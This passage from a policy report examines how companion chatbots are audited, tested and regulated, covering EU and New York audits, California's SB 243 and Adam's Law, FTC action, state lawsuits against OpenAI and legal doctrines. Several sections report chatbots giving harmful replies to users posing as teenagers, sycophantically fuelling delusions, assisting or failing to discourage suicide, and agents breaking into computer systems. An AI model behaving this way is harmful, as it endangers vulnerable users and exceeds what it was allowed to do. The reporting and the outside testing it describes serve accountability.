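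The overall audit opinions are a poor guide to safety. Stripchat, a pornographic site, was the only service with a fully positive result, while Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions. Auditors can also treat the same problem differently. X received no negative opinion on any individual duty, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many open investigations into it. Facebook and Instagram were in the same position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

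Auditors gave positive opinions much less often than average on the duties that most resemble those for chatbots. The table gives KPMG's figures for the second year.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks the service poses to society | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors' privacy, safety and security | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |

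By contrast, 87% of services got a positive opinion for keeping the supporting documents for their risk assessments. Auditors can easily check whether a file exists, but they have no agreed way to decide whether a company has reduced a risk enough.

### Procedures in place of behaviour

Albert read all 19 of the first reports and found that auditors examining the risk duties mostly checked procedure, meaning whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Three auditors thought a company was unclear about when a new feature needed its own risk assessment. They recommended clearer policies and training, but none said that a particular feature should have had its own assessment. An auditor could treat "substantial modification" in Adam's Law the same way, by checking that the operator has defined the term but not whether a particular update met the definition.

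Auditors also used the companies' own definitions. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) points out that EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. EY assessed Facebook against the text of the law, supplemented where possible by Meta's reading of it, and a company is likely to meet a standard it helped set.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok tested three duties that depend on algorithms. One was the ban on showing profile-based adverts to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditors accepted the ages users had typed in. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure. The auditors gave both companies positive conclusions.

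On a different duty, TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more candid. It admitted that it couldn't tell whether users' choices had properly changed their recommendations throughout the period, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues noticed that negative conclusions tended to follow such admissions, while unsupported claims passed. They reviewed only four reports, without the confidential annexes, so the auditors may have checked more than they published. But if the pattern is real, auditors have an incentive to say less about what they couldn't check.

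The big audit firms also stated that they gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. A social network has other parts to audit, but a chatbot audit with the same exclusion would leave out most of the product.

None of these analyses describes an auditor who measured whether users were better off. The rise in positive opinions does not prove that they were, because companies may only have improved their paperwork. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the first two sets of risk assessments and found no meaningful change in how companies described and addressed threats to elections and civic debate. That comparison covers only one subject, but it shows how audit results can improve without much change in how companies handle risks.

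The audits did make some useful facts public. Holznagel learned from them that Facebook counts 72 hours as "timely" for one kind of complaint, and that it starts to suspend people who frequently post illegal content only after seven violations in a year. Parents would similarly learn a lot if an audit disclosed how a chatbot operator defines a "credible and imminent threat", even if the auditor never questioned the definition.

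### Where auditors declined to conclude

In the first year, EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's compliance with 14 provisions, including the duties to protect minors and assess risks. EY reasoned that the Commission, which was investigating Facebook, might hold contrary evidence. An industry group that includes the big firms had recommended this approach. Holznagel finds no basis for it in the Act, and Albert suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. EY's decision left the public without an independent opinion on the duties where regulators already suspected a problem.

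An auditor can reach conclusions while an investigation is open. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on some of X's risk duties during one. It reported, for example, that X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but couldn't produce it. X cited the investigation in declining to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties. It then hired another firm, BDO, which withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation.

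Companies may change auditors for good reasons, and some European laws require them to. But BDO belongs to the same industry group, so X could expect it to be more cautious. California's law would also let an operator replace a critical auditor. The state could reduce the incentive by requiring operators to explain any change of auditor, and by stating that an open investigation is no reason to withhold a conclusion.

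### ChatGPT under the European rules

These audits will soon cover a chatbot. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks including harm to minors and to users' mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the audits will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the DSA's duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, an auditor could examine how ChatGPT picks news sources but not how it responds to someone who confides in it when it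 isn't searching the web.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City took a different approach with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit tests the tool itself by comparing how often it favours people of different sexes and races. But the law sets no limit on the gap between groups, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

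For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers that posted neither weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision. Employers judge that for themselves, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

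City officials had the same difficulty. New York's state comptroller reviewed their enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at 32 companies where the city had found one problem. Officials struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

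California could repeat this mistake. An operator that claims to exclude children, or decides that its product isn't a companion chatbot, will have no audit. The attorney general should therefore start with a list of popular chatbots and ask each operator that hasn't filed a summary to explain why.

### Tests that nobody commissioned

Advocacy groups test chatbots without the company's invitation. In 2025, Common Sense Media rated companion apps an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. In 2026 it tested ChatGPT's parental alerts from ordinary accounts, and most of the alerts never came. Such tests can reveal failures that an auditor might miss by checking only whether OpenAI sent the alerts its system had triggered.

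The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, tested ChatGPT for *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds, asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of 1,200 replies to be harmful. OpenAI responded that it was still working on how ChatGPT handles sensitive situations. The researchers used only 60 prompts, all designed to find failures, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful reply. The models have also changed since the test. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the report came out, but Adam Raine's family had sued the company in the meantime, so the test may have had little to do with that decision.

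| | Commissioned audit | Uninvited test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal documents, and sometimes logs and staff | The product that any customer gets |
| Main strength | Can find out why a safeguard failed | Can show that it failed, and publish without permission |
| Main weakness | May never try the product | Usually small, and hard to repeat after an update |
| Likely bias | The auditor wants the company to hire it again | The group may want an alarming result |

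Advocacy groups can have ties to companies too. Common Sense Media wrote a ballot measure with OpenAI in January 2026. Later that year it published harsh findings from its test of ChatGPT for Teens, so the alliance doesn't seem to have softened its judgement. It also campaigns for chatbot laws, which gives it a reason to look for failures. Readers can allow for both possible biases if the group publishes its prompts and the chatbot's replies.

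A regulator needs both kinds of evidence. The 42 attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 asked for audits that regulators could review. They also asked the companies to let academics and civil society groups test models before release and publish their findings without company approval.

### Objections and replies

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told state senators that companies had spent millions of dollars on European audits. A group representing startups added that the cost would fall hardest on small companies. Adam's Law addresses much of this by requiring audits every two years and temporarily exempting companies with revenue under $500 million. If an audit cost $5 million, the smallest company covered at first would spend about 0.5% of its revenue on audits each year. A company that size could afford this, but the audit would be poor value if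 the auditor only read policies.

In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, TechNet objects that auditors would see sensitive technical information. This is a fair concern about documents, and the law lets operators restrict copying, but it is a weak argument against testing the chatbot, because a test account reveals nothing that a customer couldn't see. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 weakens TechNet's other argument, that good internal testing may protect users just as well.

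The Chamber's best argument is that auditors need clear criteria, and that even researchers who have spent their careers studying technology's effects on children haven't reached clear conclusions. That is a good reason not to ask an accounting firm to certify that a chatbot is good for teenagers. But it doesn't apply to crisis buttons, because an auditor can count how often one appears when a child describes a plan to die.

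Vague standards make even simple duties hard to audit consistently. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a rule about labelling influencers' adverts. Auditors found all eight compliant, although they read the rule differently and some tested it more rigorously than others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes a sensible federal recommendation that auditors without agreed standards should show their work so that others can evaluate it.

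Industry groups also warn that there are too few qualified auditors. Oakland Privacy expects the market to fill the gap, with help from a state register. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants, which considers such audits part of its members' existing work, wanted any other auditors to prove their independence and competence, follow recognised standards and answer to an oversight body. Those are good conditions, but the European audits suggest that accountants will stick to procedures unless the law requires more. An audit of a crisis protocol needs a clinician and someone who can design tests.

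Better training won't solve the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay for their own audits. Supporters of AB 1405 compare AI audits to financial audits, which companies also pay for, but financial audits at least serve investors who want accurate accounts. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms or having the state fund an independent auditing body. California could also assign auditors from its register and bill the operator, which would spare taxpayers the cost and stop operators from choosing a lenient auditor.

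Confidentiality is the hardest objection to settle. The Chamber opposed sharing reports with researchers and advocacy groups, and warned that companies would write less frank risk assessments if opponents could use them in court. It is probably right about that, but the weaknesses of the European audits are known only because companies had to publish the audit reports. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, used reports on 19 services to show how poorly auditors could verify platforms' transparency data. The short summaries that California requires would not allow such an analysis.

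European officials sometimes resist such scrutiny too. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in a case where the Commission had refused to release a large platform's risk assessment. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the auditor's methods, the test results and a list of what wasn't examined, while keeping users' messages and technical details private.

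### The White House commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the federal government that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They will also set up internal safety teams. The promise is part of a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

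It's unclear whether these audits will cover psychological harm. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so companies may hire auditors before it's settled what they will check. The emphasis on internal controls suggests that auditors will examine procedures more than conversations. If the standards don't mention self-harm, delusions or dependence, an auditor could approve a company without checking how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user. The makers of Character.AI and Replika, which did badly in the Singapore crisis tests, are not among the six companies.

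### A checklist for reading an audit report

- **Question.** Did the auditor check procedures, the chatbot's replies or users' well-being? Treat a claim about one as no evidence about the others.
- **Auditor.** Who chose and paid the auditor, and did the operator recently drop a more critical one?
- **Expertise.** Did anyone on the team have clinical training and experience with children?
- **Product.** Which version did the auditor examine, was it the app that users get, and has the operator changed it since?
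- **Definitions.** Who decided what counts as a "credible and imminent threat" or a "substantial modification"?
- **Gaps.** What did the auditor leave out, and was it because of an investigation, missing records or the operator's refusal?
- **Tests.** How many different simulated users were there, did some only hint at danger, and how long were the conversations?
- **Scoring.** Who or what judged the replies, and how often did clinicians agree?
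- **Failures.** Does the report give the number of failures and the highest failure rate that the results can't rule out?
- **Vulnerable users.** Are there separate results for children, isolated people and people with signs of psychosis?
- **Follow-up.** Which earlier recommendations did the operator carry out, and did anyone retest the chatbot afterwards?
- **Outside evidence.** Do complaints, lawsuits or uninvited tests contradict the auditor's conclusions?

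## Reporting harm and enforcing the rules

Audits under Adam's Law will be infrequent, so harm that happens between them has to be discovered through operators' reports, complaints and lawsuits. Lawsuits have revealed the most so far.

### What operators must report

From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state health department. The final text of SB 243, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), lists what the reports must contain:

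- how many times the operator referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from giving replies about suicidal thoughts or actions

The report may contain nothing else, and the office must post the data online. The first reports should cover 2026.

A count of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users who write about suicide in a year. The first refers 9,000 of them to a helpline, along with 20,000 people who didn't need one. The second refers 3,000 of them, along with 1,000 people who didn't need one. The public will see only the totals, 29,000 and 4,000, and might think the first chatbot is more dangerous, even though the second missed seven times as many people. The reports also leave out delusions and dependence,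 and don't separate children from adults.

Earlier drafts of California's companion chatbot law would have required more reporting. One version, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have made operators report how often they detected suicidal thoughts. Legislators also removed a requirement to report how often minors expressed such thoughts and how often these led to a suicide attempt or death, according to *California Is Cracking Down on ‘Companion Chatbots’ With This New Law* (Rumage, 2025).

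The detection count is the bigger loss, because comparing it with the number of referrals would have shown how often an operator noticed a person in danger but made no referral. The comparison would have missed anyone the detector overlooked. Losing the count of attempts and deaths matters less, because an operator rarely learns what happened after a conversation ended. But the state could have asked operators to report the deaths they do know about. Even Adam's Law, which requires operators to keep records of such deaths among children, doesn't require them to tell the state.

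SB 243 still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although the reports no longer include any such measurement. The duty to report is also hard to enforce. The only people SB 243 expressly allows to sue are those injured by a violation, and a missing report does not injure any particular person.

### Complaints, voluntary disclosures and research data

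Adam's Law creates two channels for complaints. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must let third parties, such as parents or teachers, report child safety incidents directly to it. By January 2028, the attorney general must open a channel for consumer complaints about companion chatbots, including those that don't involve children.

The first channel is weak because the law doesn't require the operator to investigate a report, answer it or pass it on to the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the June draft would have let people see other reports made through the same channel. A mother whose son's chatbot told him to hide his medication could then have found out whether it had said the same to other children. Under the final law, only the company will know whether it did. A parent in her position should also complain to the attorney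 general once that channel opens.

Companies also publish some information voluntarily. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal intent or psychosis. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing GPT-5.6's poor self-harm results. But a company can stop publishing at any time, and rivals that publish nothing may look safer. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies asking them to report more regularly, with a public log of sycophantic and delusional output and the company's response to it, statistics on complaints, and published response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk output. They also asked each company to publish a protocol for whether and when it would report worrying conversations to parents, mental health professionals or the police.

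Researchers have little access to the data that would settle the hardest questions, and the final version of Adam's Law does not give them any. They may get more in Europe, where Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large services, which now include ChatGPT, to study the risks those services pose to society. But if the law turns out to cover only ChatGPT's search function, researchers might still be unable to get data on the conversations that matter most.

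### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' effects on minors. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published the results.

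In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so the investigation may concern AI agents that break into computer systems as much as psychological harm. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that the agency has found a violation.

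The FTC can investigate in every state and obtain internal documents that families could get only by suing. Its main weakness is that it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It has to obtain an order against the company, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Congress could change this by passing specific rules for chatbots, because the FTC can seek penalties the first time a company breaks such a rule.

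### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have been more aggressive. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in state court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical.

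The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They say ChatGPT has encouraged paranoia and delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Much of the rest of their case concerns rogue agents rather than mental health.

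Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

Three more states soon followed:

- Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 23. It wants the court to bar minors in Texas from ChatGPT, impose $10,000 per violation and order independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026).
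- California sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).
- Oregon is asking for stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion in damages (OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026)).

That makes at least twelve states. No court has decided whether their allegations are true, and some may be out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that everything in the eight complaints may predate the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The states respond that the current version may be no less dangerous, and Common Sense Media's tests of its parental alerts give that claim some support.

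Attorneys general are also politicians. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton, who brought the Texas case, was running for the US Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. This doesn't make his claims false, but it is a reason to ask why a state sues one chatbot company and not another, especially since xAI's Grok did much worse than OpenAI's model in the Singapore crisis tests.

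In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. The states could seek a similar settlement with OpenAI. It could change ChatGPT faster than most legislation, but it would bind only OpenAI and might leave the public without a ruling on what ChatGPT did.

The states can win a deception claim without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. They generally have to show that OpenAI made statements about safety that were likely to mislead ordinary consumers. OpenAI can reply that a statement was true, or too vague for anyone to rely on. Damages for injuries would still require evidence that ChatGPT caused the injuries.

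### What families have to prove

Families and injured users rely mostly on ordinary law about defective products and negligence. The rules differ between states, but in California a typical product claim has three parts:

1. The chatbot is a product. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, covers products but generally not services or ideas.
2. The product was defective. Its design may have been less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or its risks may have outweighed its benefits. Alternatively, the company may have failed to warn of a danger.
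3. The defect was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm.

A defect may be the easier part to prove. Chat logs record what the chatbot said, and a company's own tests may show that the company knew about a weakness. OpenAI's quick reversal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o would help someone harmed by that version, because it suggests that a safer design was available. The reversal wouldn't help Adam Raine's family in the same way, since he died two weeks before the update.

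Causation is much harder to prove. A log can't show what would have happened if the person had never opened the app. Many plaintiffs were already ill, and the hospital studies can't separate the effects of chatbots from those of illness. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it.

Prior illness doesn't necessarily defeat a claim, because a defendant can be liable for making an existing condition worse. In July 2026, a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). His lawyers have to show that ChatGPT made this episode worse, but not that it caused his bipolar disorder.

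OpenAI contests foreseeability in cases about violence too. It is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument is weaker when a user has repeatedly and plainly stated the danger. Better detection could increase a company's legal risk, because a company that flags a threat and does nothing would struggle to argue that it didn't know. This may tempt companies to monitor less closely, which is a good reason for the law to require detection.

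### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's parent company and Google in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her case. The judge let the product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

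The judge's ruling left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbots, although some news reports said the judge had ruled that it doesn't. Judges considering a motion to dismiss assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Character.AI could have raised free speech again once both sides had produced evidence. It never had to, because in January 2026 the companies told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, according to ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*.

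The case therefore ended without any finding that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. Other courts can follow the judge's reasoning but don't have to.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. They later added an allegation that OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before Adam died. They also allege that the company's own systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, which, if true, would help them show that his death was foreseeable.

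OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides could be right about the facts, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still give dangerous replies. A jury would have to decide which mattered more.

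In the latest known step, California courts have combined many of the suits brought by Tech Justice Law and its partners into one coordinated proceeding, number 5431, Bernard and Hendrix report. These suits probably include the Raine case, which the group helped to bring. Coordination lets one judge settle questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but each family must still prove its own harm. The Raine case does not appear to have reached trial.

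In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The total number of suits is weak evidence of how common such harm is, since lawyers choose which cases to bring.

### Penalties, and who may sue for what

California's chatbot laws add specific rights to this older law without replacing it.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law: prosecutors | Adam's Law: families |
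|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Anyone a violation injures | The attorney general, district attorneys, and some county and city lawyers | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child |
| For which breaches | Any duty in SB 243 | Any duty the law places on operators | The crisis protocol, usage reminders and similar safeguards, default settings, AI notices and the fourteen kinds of conduct |
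| Money | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 for an intentional one | Actual damages |
| Harm required | Yes | No | Yes. Emotional harm must be serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000 |

Plaintiffs can also recover reasonable legal fees. Injured people can ask for a court order under either law, but the only public prosecutor to whom Adam's Law expressly gives that power is the attorney general, so a district attorney could win penalties from an operator without being able to make it fix the product.

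If an operator carelessly released an update that switched notifications back on for 2,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $10 million (2,000 × $5,000). If it did so on purpose, the maximum would be $30 million (2,000 × $15,000). The court can order less. The same careless mistake affecting a million children could in theory cost $5 billion, so the penalties are large enough to worry even the biggest companies.

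None of those 2,000 children could sue merely for receiving the notifications. A child who stopped sleeping and developed severe anxiety might have a case, but only with evidence that the notifications caused these problems. Families can't sue under Adam's Law over a missing risk assessment, a failed age check or a skipped audit. Only prosecutors can enforce those duties, and they can act before anyone gets hurt.

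Industry groups objected that the June draft would let prosecutors obtain punitive damages without showing harm, and that every missed reminder would count as a separate violation. Legislators removed punitive damages from both kinds of suit, but the law still doesn't specify how to count violations or what makes a child "affected".

TechNet also warned that one conversation could expose a company to several overlapping suits. This is true, because both laws leave other legal claims intact. But the overlap has some value, since prosecutors have limited staff and families can sue only after harm occurs.

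### Enforcement under the chatbot laws in force

New York's first companion law has applied since November 2025 and SB 243 since January 2026, but there appears to have been no public enforcement action or court ruling under either. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that breaks the state's law. SB 243 names no public enforcer, but California prosecutors could probably enforce it through the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

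States have preferred to sue under older laws even where they have newer ones. Texas has a law against using AI to encourage self-harm, yet Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes the state's case as a consumer protection suit. This is likely partly because the best-documented deaths happened before the chatbot laws took effect. Courts have also been interpreting the older laws for decades. Until someone brings a case under the new statutes, nobody can know how a court would judge a written crisis protocol that often fails in practice.

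### Free speech

Companies can challenge chatbot laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment generally protects social media companies' editorial choices, even when algorithms carry them out. A chatbot company might argue that the same protection covers the values it trains into a model. Users also have a right to receive information, whether or not a machine has rights. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the June draft's ban on excessive sycophancy was so vague that it would invite censorship.

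Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disagree. They argue that a language model generates its reply one piece at a time, so the reply isn't a message that any person chose. They cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody* that protection may weaken as an AI system makes more of the decisions itself, and legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that the government may stop an AI that operates on its own. They add that an adult who said most of the listed things to a child would probably face criminal or civil liability.

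Awkwardly, the staff's argument may give a company that writes careful rules for its model a better free speech defence than one that leaves the model's behaviour to chance. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, publish detailed documents on how their models should talk, so they can say that people chose the message, at least in part. Eugene Volokh and other legal scholars, whom the staff also quote, warn that it would be hard to draw clear lines based on the amount of human involvement.

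Courts will probably treat the rules differently. A time limit or a duty to assess risks doesn't depend on the chatbot's opinions, so it should be easier to defend. Bans on encouraging a child to self-harm have a strong justification. New York's ban on offering a minor "personal opinions" looks much more vulnerable to a challenge, because it restricts harmless speech as well as harmful speech. Under Adam's Law, if a court strikes down one provision, the rest survive.

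### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, is the main reason people can rarely sue social media companies over what users post. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

Section 230 fits chatbots badly because the company's own model generates the reply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, although the Court didn't decide the question. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, when it asked the court to dismiss the Garcia case.

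Companies may still have an argument when a chatbot that searches the web quotes a dangerous page word for word, or when a user wrote the description of a Character.AI character. But the statute also treats anyone who helps create content as a provider of that content. An operator whose model turns a user's two-line description into months of romantic conversation would struggle to argue that someone else provided all of it.

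### Federal preemption

Congress can override state laws (preemption), but a president can't do so by executive order alone. President Trump's December 2025 order instead set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that keep burdensome ones.

The order calls for a proposed national framework that would replace many state AI laws but leave state child safety protections in place. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) says this exception cleared the way for new chatbot laws in states run by either party.

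The exception covers only what the administration asks Congress to do. It doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, though the task force does not appear to have challenged a companion chatbot law so far. The exception also does little for adults. SB 243's crisis protocol protects users of every age, so a federal law that spared only child safety rules might remove that protection for adults.

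### Bills in Congress

Two Senate bills would create national rules. One of them, the GUARD Act, would forbid companies to provide companion chatbots to minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously in 2026. MultiState warns that it could override state laws. Newsom's objection to AB 1064 also applies to the GUARD Act.

The other bill, the U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0*, comes from Jon Husted, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat. It would require accounts, age checks and parental controls, and sort chatbots into three groups with increasingly strict rules:

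- Educational chatbots would have to remind minors every three hours that they aren't human.
- Companions would have to do so every hour, suggest breaks every 90 minutes and keep no memory of earlier conversations with a minor.
- Chatbots used for mental health support could serve minors only under a licensed professional's supervision.

The bill is stronger on enforcement than on coverage. Violating it would count as breaking an FTC rule, so the agency could seek penalties for a company's first violation. State attorneys general could also sue, but not over the same violation while an FTC case against the company was pending. The bill would give families no new right to sue. The FTC would publish a yearly report on how companies comply with the rules for companions and mental health chatbots.

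But a product counts as a companion only if its main purpose is education or simulating a relationship, and the bill excludes chatbots built for productivity or research. ChatGPT could well fall outside the bill, as it would have in Adam Raine's case. The bill would also make operators notify a parent whenever a child using a companion expressed suicidal thoughts, even if that parent was dangerous. Adam's Law handles both problems better.

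The CHAT Act doesn't expressly override state chatbot laws. One clause preserves state privacy and security laws unless they are inconsistent with the Act, and courts would have to decide whether the Act overrides other state laws. Neither bill appears to have passed either chamber. Unless enacted, both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.
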